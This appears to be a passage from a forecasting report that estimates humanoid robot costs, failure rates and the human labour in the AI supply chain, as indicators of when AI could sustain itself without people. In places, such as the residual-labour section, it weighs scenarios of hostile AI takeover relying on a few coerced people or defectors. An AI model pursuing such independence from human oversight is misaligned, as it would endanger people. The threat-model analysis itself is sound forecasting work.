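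This price could fall while the average price of humanoids rose. Suppose that most humanoids sold so far were $10,000 entertainment robots, and that the cheapest qualifying robot then drops from $100,000 to $60,000 in a year. If factories responded by ordering thousands of them, the average price would rise even though robot labour had become much cheaper. Morgan Stanley's forecasts may reflect a milder version of this effect. The bank expects China's humanoid market to grow from $2 billion in 2026 to $15 billion in 2030, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). Combined with its forecasts of 50,000 robots in 2026 and 446,000 in 2030, that implies an average price of $40,000 in 2026 and still about $34,000 in 2030.

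Following the price of one model would be simpler. The G1 is a good candidate because it has been on sale since 2024, but its two published prices can't be compared directly. One is a starting price in yuan at its Chinese launch, and the other is a dollar price that may include export costs or different equipment. Software updates could also make the same robot more capable, so its price alone could understate progress.

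To publish a reliable series, the laboratory would need:

- the prices that buyers actually paid, with the exact model, hands and software, and any subsidy or tariff
- test results for robots bought anonymously, so that makers couldn't supply specially prepared machines
- the cost of compulsory service contracts and software subscriptions
- the maker's production cost, or at least its gross profit, to separate cheaper production from a price war.

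Prices and test results would be enough to start this indicator. Production costs are harder to get, but more companies will publish them if they go public like Unitree.

The series would probably be blank at first, because no robot would pass at any price. The year of the first entry would be strong evidence. If no robot qualified by about 2031, Cotra's median date would be hard to reach. Lee's forecast would be consistent with a series that stayed blank for decades.

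The higher the first qualifying robot's price, the more robots companies would also have to make before learning brought the price down to $20,000. If the first robot cost $100,000 and companies had made 1,000 of them, a 20% learning rate would bring the price down to $20,000 after about 150,000 robots. At a 10% rate, it would take about 40 million. If the first robot cost $1 million, as in Lee's example, it would take about 190 million even at the 20% rate, and companies would need a much cheaper design to reach $20,000 sooner.

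## How long robots last and who repairs them

Lee would watch repairability as well as cost, because a cheap robot is a poor bargain if it breaks down every week. Companies publish very little about breakdowns or repairs. One of the most detailed accounts of a humanoid in a factory covers about 1,250 hours of work, but the maker does not say how often the robot broke down. Breakdown and repair rates matter more for self-sufficient AI than for an ordinary business, because no people would do the repairs. The robots would have to do more work over their lifetimes than it takes to repair and replace them.

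### Four measures of durability

The mean time between failures shows how often a robot breaks down, but not how long it is out of action. Repair time runs from the breakdown until the robot is back at work, so it includes any wait for a technician or a spare part. Availability is the share of the time that the robot is in working order:

Availability = time between failures / (time between failures + repair time)

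Service life is the total number of hours a robot works before it is no longer worth repairing.

A robot that runs day and night, breaks down every 200 operating hours on average and takes 10 hours to repair would be available 200/210, or 95%, of the time. If its service life were 10,000 operating hours, it would break down about 50 times, spend 500 hours under repair and wear out after a little over 14 months.

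Repair time can matter as much as how often a robot breaks down. If the elbow motor in Lee's example wore out after a week and the robot was then away for two weeks for repair at the factory, the robot would be available only a third of the time. If someone on site could fit a new motor in an hour, the robot would be available more than 99% of the time with equally short-lived motors, though the owner would need about 52 new ones a year.

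### What companies have reported

Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes an eleven-month project at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The company's second-generation humanoid, Figure 02, placed sheet-metal parts in a fixture for other robots to weld. It worked ten-hour shifts on weekdays and loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours. Figure wanted it to place all three parts in each cycle correctly more than 99% of the time, finish each cycle within 84 seconds and need no human help during a shift. Assembly Magazine says the company did not share data on how well the robots met these goals.

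At three parts per 84-second cycle, loading 90,000 parts would take 30,000 cycles, or 700 hours. The other 550 hours in the published total may have gone on waiting for the production line, slow cycles or recovering from problems. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* calculates that the robot loaded just under 72 parts an hour, and adds that carmakers publish almost no comparisons with human workers.

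The forearm failed more often than any other part. It had three degrees of freedom in a small space where heat builds up, and it contained a circuit board that passed signals between the main computer and the wrist motors. In the next model, Figure 03, the company removed this board and the cables that moved with the wrist, and connected each motor's controller directly to the main computer.

Figure calls the hardware failures "minimal". Over 1,250 hours, five failures would mean an average of about 250 hours between failures, and 25 would mean 50. Even if there were no failures, the true average could be only about 420 hours, by the rule of three. The project also provides little evidence about service life, because Figure retired the whole Figure 02 fleet once the new model was out.

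Reports from other factories focus on speed and success rates. Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that UBTECH admits its Walker S2 is only 30 to 50% as productive as a human worker. A person has to change the robot's hands when it switches tasks, and Jacobs says continuous factory work will require more durable joints. ITHome reports that AgiBot's factory robots are contributing steadily more to production, but gives no breakdown rate.

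Xiaomi claims that its humanoid robot now succeeds 98% of the time at feeding nuts to a car production line, up from 90.2% four months earlier. Human workers manage about 99%. Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026) calculates that the robot would fail almost eight times in an eight-hour shift, and a person fewer than four times. It also notes that much is still unknown, including how often people had to step in, how long they took to fix each error and how often the robot needed servicing.

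Agility's Digit robots could provide much better evidence. Jacobs reports in *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead* that the company has deployed hundreds of them to move items around warehouses, for customers that include Amazon and the car-parts maker Schaeffler. Jacobs does not say how often they break down. If 200 of them each worked 2,000 hours a year, they would log 400,000 hours, over 300 times as many as Figure reported from BMW. Agility's repair records would then give a fairly precise mean time between failures.

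Shops are a hard test for robots because they have long opening hours and their stock keeps changing. ITHome says these conditions expose reliability problems that laboratory benchmarks miss, and names Galbot among the companies that work in shops. But the published details are again mostly about speed. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) describes a Galbot robot in a pharmaceutical warehouse that took about 40 seconds to move each item to a chute. Galbot says newer installations are twice as fast.

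In November 2026 AgiBot livestreamed six of its robots working for 24 hours in a Shanghai convenience store. NDTV's *Two Humanoid Robots Fail 24-Hour Convenience Store Shift Challenge* (2026) reports that they completed 1,730 tasks, including 683 customer greetings. Two robots fell short, one because it wandered out of the store after a full bin blocked its route, and the other because it restocked shelves too slowly. Neither problem was a mechanical breakdown, but a day is too short to show that the hardware is reliable. Six robots that each broke down every 100 hours on average would still have about a one in four chance of finishing the day without a breakdown.

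### Testing one joint at a time

Companies can learn how durable a robot's parts are sooner by bending them repeatedly on a test bench. Al Bayan reports that 1X has put some of the wrist joints of its NEO robot through more than two million cycles under heavy loads. Reflex, an American robot maker, wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*.

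Figure estimates that its robot in the BMW project took at least 1.2 million steps in 1,250 hours, or about eight steps a minute with each leg. A part that bent that often would reach two million cycles after about 4,200 hours, or six months of nonstop work, and 20 million after nearly five years.

A robot breaks down much more often than any one of its joints. If it has 30 joints, and each fails independently every 10,000 hours on average, some joint will fail about every 333 hours. For the robot to average 10,000 hours between joint failures, each joint would have to average 300,000. Bench tests also leave out some conditions that robots face at work, such as dust, knocks and heat from neighbouring motors. In the same month as the shop challenge, a Unitree G1 overheated while climbing more than 3,100 steps on Mount Tai in China, and event staff had to carry it down. According to de Boer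 (2026), in *A Humanoid Robot Got Carried Down a Mountain on a Stretcher*, Unitree did not identify which component was responsible.

### How far behind industrial arms are humanoids?

Makers of conventional industrial arms often advertise tens of thousands of hours between failures, and many arms stay in use for ten years or more. These arms have an easier job than humanoids, since a typical arm has six joints instead of dozens, stands in one place, draws power from the mains and repeats the same movements.

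Renault has 11,000 conventional robots in its factories, according to Centrum.cz. If each worked 4,000 hours a year and failed once every 50,000 hours, Renault would have about 880 failures a year, or two or three a day. If they failed every 250 hours instead, it would have 176,000 failures a year, or about 480 a day, and would need many technicians to repair them.

Renault plans to have ten humanoids at work by the end of 2026 and 350 a year later. If Renault published failure rates for both kinds of robot, they would be more useful for comparison than separate claims from the robots' makers.

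### Making robots easier to repair

Boston Dynamics designed the latest Atlas with repairs in mind. SlashGear's *Boston Dynamics' Atlas Robot Just Got A Major Upgrade* calls broken wires one of the biggest reliability problems in humanoids and reports that the company removed the wires that used to cross the robot's rotating joints. KultureGeek reports that a technician can replace each motor unit in the robot's new, cable-free hand separately.

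Boston Dynamics says that customers can replace any of the robot's limbs on site in under five minutes, and it plans to train their maintenance staff. It has also reduced the number of different parts in the robot, which makes spares easier to stock. If a robot had ten kinds of motor, a remote mine would need at least ten spares to be ready for any motor failure, but with two kinds it could manage with two.

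Atlas can also change its own battery. Boston Dynamics says this takes less than three minutes and is necessary about every four hours. The robot would lose a little over 1% of its time to battery changes, compared with 27% if it had to stand still for an hour and a half to recharge. The batteries also wear out. One that lasted for 2,000 four-hour charges would provide 8,000 hours of work, so a robot working around the clock would use up slightly more than one a year.

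These are the company's own claims, and customers have not yet had large fleets of Atlas robots to test them on. Replacing a limb quickly keeps the robot working, but the broken limb still has to be repaired. Suppose each robot has a limb fail every 200 hours and a workshop takes 40 hours to fix it. The owner would need about one spare limb for every five robots, plus 40 hours of repair work for each failure. Fast replacement therefore solves much of Lee's problem for a factory owner, but an AI population without people would also have to do the repairs itself.

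### Robots that repair or build other robots

Changing a battery is the simplest kind of self-maintenance, and UBTECH's robots have done it in demonstrations. A person still has to swap the Walker S2's hands, but the company's engineers are working on a hand versatile enough to make that unnecessary.

Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, told the Hindustan Times that a robot will be able to assemble other robots of its kind in less than two years. Engadget's *Humanoid taps Bosch for humanoid robot production* speculates that the British company Humanoid's robots may one day assemble their successors. In the test that led to the company's deal with Bosch, the robots moved boxes from a conveyor belt to a trolley, a much simpler task than assembling a robot.

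A robot that assembled another robot would be doing only a small part of the work needed to make one. Fox News' *Humanoid robots hit mass production in China* describes a Leju Robotics production line with 24 assembly stages and 77 inspection steps that produces a robot every 30 minutes. With one worker at each assembly stage, final assembly would take 12 hours of labour per robot. Much more labour goes into making the motors, gears, chips and batteries before they reach the factory.

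Repair would be a more informative demonstration than assembly, because each fault can be different. A robot would have to work out why another one had stopped, take off a limb, replace its worn motor and put the robot back to work without a remote operator.

### The cost per useful hour

Purchase price, breakdowns and speed all affect whether a robot is worth using. The cost per useful hour combines them:

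Cost per useful hour = (purchase + repairs + energy + human supervision) / hours of successful work

A useful hour here means as much successful work as a person does in an hour. The table compares three imaginary robots. The first costs $113,000, the estimated average price of UBTECH's full-size humanoids. It works at 40% of human speed, the middle of the range the company gives for its Walker S2. The third works at 80% of human speed, which Jacobs gives as the target for 2027. Each repair costs $500, each robot uses half a kilowatt of electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and one person paid $20 an hour looks after ten robots.

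| | Today's speed | Cheap but fragile | Durable and faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $113,000 | $25,000 | $113,000 |
| Service life | 10,000 hours | 2,000 hours | 20,000 hours |
| Time between failures | 200 hours | 40 hours | 200 hours |
| Speed compared with a person | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Repairs | $25,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Energy | $750 | $150 | $1,500 |
| Supervision | $20,000 | $4,000 | $40,000 |
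| Useful hours | 4,000 | 800 | 16,000 |
| **Cost per useful hour** | **$40** | **$68** | **$13** |

The robot with the lowest purchase price costs the most per hour of work. The durable robot costs the same to buy as the first, but an hour of its work costs a third as much, which is less than the roughly $20 an hour that an American manual worker earns. The first robot would have to work for about 33,000 hours to pay for itself, more than three times its service life.

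If a robot's hands wear out quickly, replacing them could cost more than the robot's work is worth. The hands of Tesla's Optimus cost about $9,500, according to the analysis that Miller describes. If the first robot needed a new pair at that price every 1,000 hours, they would add $9.50 to its hourly cost, which is more than the $8 worth of work it does in an hour.

The formula also leaves out the cost of preparing the workplace. Ani Kelkar, a partner at McKinsey, told the Wall Street Journal that the machine accounts for about $20 of every $100 companies spend deploying robots, and the rest goes on safety systems that protect people. If that ratio applied to the first robot, its cost per useful hour would rise from $40 to about $150. Humanoids may avoid some of this expense because they are lighter than most industrial robots. In TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime*,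 the Omdia analyst Lian Jye Su also includes the cost of recalibrating the robots and reorganising work around them.

Boston Dynamics says that most customers will recover the cost of Atlas within two years. Centrum.cz reports that nobody has yet publicly demonstrated a payback on a factory line. Published evidence of a payback that includes repair and supervision costs would therefore be a significant sign of progress.

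### When a robot population could sustain itself

Robots without human owners would not have to be profitable, but they would have to repair and replace themselves. Whether they could do this depends on four quantities:

- *h* is the number of hours a robot works between failures.
- *r* is the number of robot-hours needed to fix each failure.
- *L* is the robot's service life in working hours.
- *B* is the number of robot-hours needed to build a new robot.

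Both *r* and *B* include the work of making parts and materials, from mining onward. *B* also includes a share of the work of building and maintaining the robot factories.

A robot fails 1/*h* times per working hour on average, so repairs use up *r*/*h* of its labour. It also wears out after *L* hours, so the population must spend *B*/*L* of its labour on replacements. The share left over is:

Labour left over = 1 − *r*/*h* − *B*/*L*

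If the result is above zero, the robots can maintain their numbers and have time for other work. If it is below zero, they wear out faster than they can repair and replace themselves. The values below are illustrations:

| | Durable robots | Fragile robots |
|---|---|---|
| Hours between failures (*h*) | 500 | 100 |
| Robot-hours per repair (*r*) | 50 | 60 |
| Service life in hours (*L*) | 20,000 | 5,000 |
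| Robot-hours to build one (*B*) | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Labour spent on repairs | 10% | 60% |
| Labour spent on replacements | 10% | 60% |
| **Labour left over** | **80%** | **−20%** |

A hundred of the fragile robots would create enough repair and construction work for 120 robots. People could do the extra work today, and the robots might still be useful to them. Without people, the number of robots would fall to zero.

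For AI to be self-sufficient, the leftover labour must be above zero, because it also has to run the rest of the AI supply chain, including the power plants, data centres and chip factories. Any labour beyond that can go into growth. If the durable robots spent all their spare labour on making more robots, their numbers would double in about 1,700 working hours, or ten weeks of nonstop work. If they could use only a tenth of it for this, doubling would take about two years. Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of about one year for the first doubling lies between the two.

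*B* is the hardest quantity to estimate. Unitree spends about $9,100 making a humanoid. If all of that money eventually paid for labour at $6 an hour, making the robot would take about 1,500 hours of human work. The true figure could be lower, because some of the money becomes suppliers' profits, or higher, because a robot that could repair machines would probably be more complicated. Robots that worked at 40% of human speed would need about 3,800 hours to do the same work. Faster robots would get more done and also take less time to build and repair each other.

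The condition assumes that robots can do every step. If they could do 99% of a repair but not fit one kind of bearing, the robots that needed that bearing would stay broken. The formula would be no use until someone solved that problem, which is why Lee worries about the last 1% of each job.

### Fleet size depends on lifetime

If factories make the same number of robots every year, the fleet eventually stops growing. Suppose they make a million a year and each lasts three years. The fleet reaches one million after the first year, two million after the second and three million after the third. From then on, a million new robots arrive each year and a million old ones wear out. The general rule is:

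Fleet size = yearly output × lifetime in years

If output stayed at the roughly 700,000 working humanoids a year that Interact Analysis forecasts for 2035, the fleet would level off at about 2.1 million if each robot lasted three years, or seven million if each lasted ten. Maintaining a fleet of 100 million robots, Lee's lower figure, would require 50 million new ones a year if they lasted two years, or 10 million if they lasted ten.

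Lifetimes in years can be misleading because some robots work longer hours than others. A robot with a service life of 20,000 hours lasts ten years if it works 2,000 hours a year, a single shift, but only two and a half years if it works 8,000. If the same number of robots were built each year, a fleet working the longer hours would level off at a quarter of the size but do the same total amount of work. Forecasters should therefore multiply the number of robots built each year by their service life in hours to estimate how much work a fleet can sustain each year.

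### Would frequent breakdowns matter in a small fleet?

Lee conceded in the debate that if an AI population needed only about a thousand humanoid bodies, it could manage with robots that broke down once a week by constantly repairing or replacing them. But he suggested that an AI-run society would need tens of millions of human bodies.

A stockpile of replacement robots runs out faster when more robots are working. Suppose each robot broke down after a week and the AIs threw it away. A thousand working robots would need a thousand replacements a week, so the roughly 54,000 humanoids made in 2026 would last about a year. Ten million working robots would use up the same stockpile in less than an hour.

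This could help a small AI population survive for a while after losing human help, but would not make it self-sufficient. Once the stockpile ran out, the robots would have to build their own replacements, and the share of labour they could spare would depend on *r*, *h*, *B* and *L*, not on fleet size. Building replacements could even be harder for a small fleet, because making motors and chips requires many different jobs, however few of these parts are needed. Lee's concession therefore matters most for the early years of a crisis, and for anyone who expects AI systems to need very few bodies.

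### Is reliability a good leading indicator?

Reliability clearly passes the first of the four tests, which is whether an indicator tracks something that matters. A robot population that needed more labour for its own upkeep than it could supply would not be able to sustain itself, however good its hands and controllers were.

This indicator should also change early enough to be useful, because buyers are unlikely to order millions of robots until smaller fleets have proved durable. A robot running nonstop takes about 2.3 years to reach 20,000 hours. If companies are to start building robots in very large numbers around 2031, as Cotra's median date would probably require, durable designs should be in long trials by about 2028.

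As an indicator, reliability scores lowest on prompt publication, because private companies have little reason to release records that might put off customers. Buyers such as Renault or Amazon could publish them instead, or insurers could collect them from many fleets. The most useful report would give the number of robots, their total working hours, every breakdown, the human hours spent on each repair and the age at which robots left service.

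The mean time between failures can also rise without robots becoming more reliable. A company could give its robots easier work, replace parts before they fail or count only the breakdowns that need an outside technician. New fleets look especially reliable. If 1,000 new robots each work for 100 hours and ten of them break down, their mean time between failures is 10,000 hours, even though no robot has worked for more than 100. This is a serious problem in measuring the reliability of humanoids, because shipments have been growing so fast that most of the humanoids in use are new.

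Comparing robots of the same age would avoid that mistake. If robots that had worked 5,000 hours still averaged 1,000 hours between failures in 2029, and customers' own staff could fix most faults within an hour, Lee would have good reason to move his forecast earlier. If robots that old were still failing every few days, or companies were still scrapping robots before they reached 5,000 hours, Cotra's date of 2036 would be much harder to defend.

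## How many people the AI supply chain still needs

Robots that could repair one another would replace many technicians, but AI systems would still depend on miners, electricians and the engineers who keep chip factories running. Residual human labour is the number of people whose work the AI supply chain still needs, and AI can be self-sufficient only when that number is zero. Cotra guesses that it is in the tens of millions today. Nobody publishes a count, and the available figures suggest that automation does not always reduce the number of people needed. TSMC's chip factories are highly automated, yet the company employs more than five times as many people as it did in 2000.

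### Humanoids or any kind of automation?

In their debate, Lee wanted to track humanoid robots, while Cotra wanted to track automation of any kind. Lee argued that companies could expand a system of specialised robots and human helpers, such as the people who unload self-driving trucks. A boom in specialised robots could therefore raise output enormously while leaving AI just as dependent on humans.

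Cotra would count a driverless truck as progress if it reduced the number of people the AIs need. That number also matters for the risk of an AI takeover. Hostile AI systems that needed a million workers would have to control a large society, but if they needed only hundreds or thousands, a small group of coerced people or defectors might be enough.

Specialised robots are still far more common than humanoids. Factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025) by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). The IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) puts the 2025 figure above 600,000 and forecasts 655,000 for 2026 and 806,000 for 2029, growth of about 7% a year. China's electronics industry alone installed 96,400 in 2025, according to the IFR's *China Installs 59 Percent of World's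 Industrial Robots* (2026).

Humanoid shipments are growing much faster, and in 2026 there should be about one new humanoid for every 12 new industrial robots. By that measure, the sign Lee is waiting for has begun to appear. But if only about 5,400 of those humanoids do productive work, the ratio is closer to one for every 120.

Even the most automated countries still have far more factory workers than robots. The International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026) reports a world average of 152 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or one for every 66. South Korea has the highest density, with one robot for every nine employees. At the world average, the global stock of five million robots implies that factories employ about 330 million people.

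The number of industrial robots has slightly more than doubled in seven years. If it kept doubling every seven years and factory employment stayed the same, there would be one robot per worker in about 2067. China's robot density rose by 147% between 2020 and 2025, and at that pace China would reach that ratio in about 2047. Factories could still need people at that point, because a welding robot can do the work of several welders but cannot repair itself.

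### The arithmetic of the last 1%

The number of people a supply chain needs depends on how much work machines leave undone and on how much the chain produces:

People needed = (1 − automated share) × people the same output would need without automation

Suppose that today's output would take ten million people without automation:

| Automated share | Output | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Today's | 500,000 |
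| 99% | Today's | 100,000 |
| 99% | Five times today's | 500,000 |
| 99.9% | Five times today's | 50,000 |
| 99.9% | Fifty times today's | 500,000 |

Raising automation from 95% to 99% of the work cuts the number of people needed to a fifth, but a fivefold rise in output cancels that reduction. The number falls only if the unautomated share shrinks faster than output grows.

If the AI supply chain needs 30 million people today, that number would have to halve about 15 times to drop below 1,000. To get there by early 2036, Cotra's date, it would have to halve every seven or eight months. If output also doubled every year, the unautomated share of the work would have to halve about every four and a half months.

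However, the number of people needed might barely change for years and then drop suddenly, because one general-purpose robot could take over thousands of odd jobs at about the same time. Planned Obsolescence predicts that automated AI research will produce systems that can learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. After that, Cotra expects the main work to be building enough robots and putting AI in enough places.

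The formula also assumes that people can share the remaining work, which is hard when it is spread across the world. Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile that needs a person for 1% of its tasks. Someone has to be there, even if they have little to do. He mentions similar problems with climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables and crawling through narrow spaces to connect them. Because of these scattered tasks, he expects AI to need far more than a few thousand people.

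A rough calculation shows why location matters. Globaia's online atlas of the AI supply chain covers 109 stages and 394 sites. Suppose each site needed ten kinds of human help at any hour, each from a different person on site. Covering one job around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, so the sites would need about 16,500 people. The real chain has many more sites than the atlas shows.

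But the AIs might accept delays that a company would not. If each team travelled between ten sites, the same 394 sites would need only about 1,650 people, although a broken machine might stand idle for days. Any count of the people AI needs should therefore specify how much lost output would be tolerable.

### Mining and refining

Some of the world's most automated mines are in Western Australia, where Rio Tinto supervises driverless trucks and trains from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. People still repair the vehicles, replace worn conveyor belts and clear blocked crushers. This work is much harder to automate than driving the same private roads all day. The company still employs tens of thousands of people worldwide.

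Refineries need few people to monitor normal production, since control systems already regulate temperatures and flows. Most of the physical work is inspecting and replacing pumps, valves and furnace linings. These jobs are irregular and often dirty, so they would be a good test of general-purpose robots.

Employment statistics do not show how many miners and refinery workers AI depends on, because the same copper goes into data centres, cars and houses.

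### Chip factories and the machines inside them

An engineer at a Samsung chip factory in the United States argues in *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* that factories making the most advanced chips are already fully automated except for maintenance and repair. This supports Lee's suspicion that machines now do most of the routine work.

TSMC's 2025 annual report describes similar automation. Overhead systems carry silicon wafers around the factory and between neighbouring factory areas, and AI-assisted software chooses the machine that processes them next. Other AI systems look for defects and failing equipment. The company is also introducing robots, but says they are meant to make staff more productive, not replace them.

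TSMC nevertheless had 83,825 employees at the end of 2024:

| Group | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals, such as engineers | 40,477 | 48% |
| Technicians | 24,404 | 29% |
| Assistants | 10,207 | 12% |
| Managers | 8,737 | 10% |

If AI could do all the work of the managers and professionals, TSMC would need 59% fewer people without any new robots. The true reduction would be smaller, because many engineers also work on the machines by hand. Even so, the number of people AI needs could fall substantially without any increase in humanoid robots. Lee's indicator would not detect this change, though he could reply that the factory would still stop without its technicians.

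TSMC's workforce has grown despite its automation because the company makes far more chips than it used to. It had 15,880 employees in 2000 (Stock Analysis, *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (TSM)*) and now has more than 90,000 (TaiwanPlus, *TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year*). Another 18 chip factories and packaging plants are under construction or have recently broken ground (Brown, 2026, *TSMC Symposium*).

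The Samsung engineer cites an industry projection that capacity for the most advanced chips will grow by 14% a year. At that rate, the labour per chip would have to fall by about 12% a year to keep the number of workers constant.

The engineer does not expect humanoids to replace technicians soon. A robot could ruin a lot of production by confusing two similar seals, so a factory would test it for months before trusting it with a machine worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Technicians are scarce, but training one takes eight weeks to two years, which may be faster than developing a reliable robot. The engineer is only moderately confident in this analysis and says chip makers keep much of the relevant information secret.

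People do more of the work in building chip-making equipment. ASML, the Dutch company that builds the most advanced lithography machines, has 44,027 employees, according to Stock Analysis. The Samsung engineer says that one of these machines takes four or five months to assemble, or seven to nine including installation at the customer's factory. ASML also depends on suppliers of mirrors, lasers and other precision parts, whose workers are not among the 44,027.

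Specialised automation is most cost-effective when a machine repeats the same movement millions of times, as in a chip factory. ASML makes its most advanced chipmaking machines in small numbers, so it has less reason to design a robot for each assembly step. General-purpose robots may therefore matter more for assembling these machines than in the chip factories that use them.

### Power stations, data centres and robot factories

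A large nuclear plant typically employs several hundred people, while a gas plant may need only a few dozen and a solar farm can run for long periods with nobody on site. People also have to build the plants, repair power lines after storms and make the spare parts. AI Impacts points out that the electricity grid has countless parts that can break, and that many of the steps in replacing them require people. Solar power would reduce the daily work, but making the panels would still take labour.

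Data centres take many more people to build than to run. A large site can employ thousands of construction workers, including electricians and pipe fitters, and then operate with a few hundred people or fewer. AI Impacts says that the chips last about five to seven years. If a data centre had 100,000 chips that lasted six years on average, about 46 would need replacing each day. At half an hour each, that would take 23 hours of work, or about three people's daily shifts. If AI companies keep building data centres rapidly, construction will need far more workers than replacing chips will.

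Robot making is already partly automated. A photograph in the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026) shows robots made by the Japanese company Yaskawa assembling other robots. But Unitree's direct labour may be only a small part of the human work that goes into each of its humanoids. Unitree spends roughly $700 per humanoid on direct labour, which would pay for about 120 hours at $6 an hour, while the total from the mine onwards may be 1,500 hours.

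If each humanoid takes 1,500 hours of labour to make, the 54,000 or so made in 2026 would take about 40,000 people working full-time for a year. Making ten million a year in the same way would take 7.5 million people. A rapid increase in robot production could therefore make AI more dependent on human labour until robots took over enough of the work of making robots.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

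Running a factory takes workers' tacit knowledge as well as machines and instruction manuals. Tacit knowledge is skill that nobody has written down, such as knowing which setting stops a particular machine from producing a specific fault.

Lee illustrates the importance of workers' knowledge with a thought experiment. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. The delay would come entirely from missing knowledge, since there would still be billions of people physically able to do the work. AI systems with excellent robots could face the same problem.

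The AIs would also have to restart chip production before their existing chips wore out. If those chips lasted five to seven years and restarting production took decades, most of the AI population would stop running before new chips were available. The AIs could gain time by keeping some chips in storage or by making older types that are easier to produce. But they would need to have learned much of the industry's tacit knowledge before the people disappeared.

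In her first reply to Lee, Cotra says she expects companies to have already trained AI on this knowledge by reinforcement learning, because automating the work of a skilled Taiwanese technician is profitable. TSMC has begun to put some of its experience into software. It says simplified programming tools let it turn years of manufacturing experience into standard processes, and it is combining generative AI with expert knowledge to find the causes of production problems faster.

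The blog post *Silicon Leash* argues that even complete surveillance of a factory would not show why an expert felt that something was wrong with a batch of chips. It predicts that AI will depend on human cooperation for at least a decade.

An AI would not need to know what the expert was thinking, though, if it could learn which sensor readings came before a bad batch. This would be harder when the sensors missed what the expert had noticed, and the Samsung engineer says they often fail to capture the signal an AI would need. So Cotra's reply works best for skills that leave a trace in the factory's data.

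Her second reply is that AI may become good enough at learning that it can work out the rest through its own experiments. A very intelligent system should need fewer experiments than people do, but it could not make each one much faster. According to the Samsung engineer, a wafer can take months to pass through the factory, and a change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350. If each round of tests took three months, eight rounds would take two years.

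Factories can test many settings at once, and companies introducing the most advanced chips have needed one to two years of repeated production tests. Lee's estimate of "decades" therefore seems too long for one factory with working machines and good records. But those companies had experienced staff and suppliers who could deliver replacement parts. An AI population would have to relearn many connected industries at the same time, and a delay in one could stop the others.

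New factories abroad could help show how quickly this knowledge is moving into software. TSMC's first Arizona plant began mass production in 2024, and Brown reports that a second should start making more advanced chips in the second half of 2027. TSMC could publish how many experienced workers it sends to each new plant and how long the plant takes to reach normal quality. The best comparison would be a plant in a country where TSMC has no trained local staff, because the second Arizona plant can borrow people from the first.

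### Why it is hard to count the people AI needs

The number of people the AI supply chain still needs is closer to Cotra's definition than any measure of robots, because it covers hands, controllers, reliability and deployment together. Its main weakness is that it depends on how far along the supply chain the count goes. TSMC and ASML together employ about 134,000 people, less than 1% of even 20 million, so if Cotra's guess is right, nearly everyone AI depends on works elsewhere.

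It is difficult to decide which workers count as part of the AI supply chain. Suppose AI uses 1% of the copper from a mine with 1,000 workers. A proportional count would assign ten of them to AI. But the mine might need at least 300 people to operate at all, and without them AI would lose that copper. Counting all 300 better reflects what AI depends on, but doing the same at every mine, port and power station could mean counting workers across much of the world economy.

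Other people have to provide the workers' food, housing and medical care. This could help explain why Lee thinks a society run by AI with human workers would need tens of millions of people. To track progress, researchers should choose one boundary for whom to count and keep to it, even if it is partly arbitrary. They could publish a narrow count of workers in chips, power and data centres alongside a broader one that includes the people who support them.

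Employment can also stay high after the workers are no longer needed. Safety rules may require a person on site, managers may not trust a new robot, and contracts may make dismissals expensive. In other cases, a company's headcount can understate how many people its work requires. If TSMC gave its maintenance work to a contractor, its own workforce would shrink, but the factory would depend on just as many people.

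A single total of the people the AI supply chain needs would hide changes in the kinds of people it needs. If AI directs human workers before robots replace them, as Davidson and Hadshar expect, the total could rise even as the supply chain stops needing engineers and managers. Researchers should count people with rare skills separately from people an AI could direct through an earpiece.

Output per worker would show progress earlier than the total number of workers, because growing production can keep the number of workers up even as automation spreads. TSMC's four largest factory complexes can process more than 13 million wafers a year, which is more than 500 for each of the company's technicians. If this figure rose by half in three years without more outsourcing, TSMC would need less technician labour for each wafer, even if it were hiring more technicians. A change in TSMC's mix of products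 could also affect the figure, because advanced chips need more processing steps than simple ones.

A more direct test is how long a site can run with no people there and no remote help. A company could try this at one data centre or one section of a factory, then count how many people it needed to restore normal production. Earthquakes in Taiwan are already a harder version of this test, and TSMC is developing a system to help its automated wafer transport recover from them. If chip factories could run for months and recover from a serious earthquake without people in the early 2030s, Cotra's date would look realistic for that part of the chain. If they still stopped within days because nobody was there to replace a pump, people would still be essential, even if each factory employed very few.
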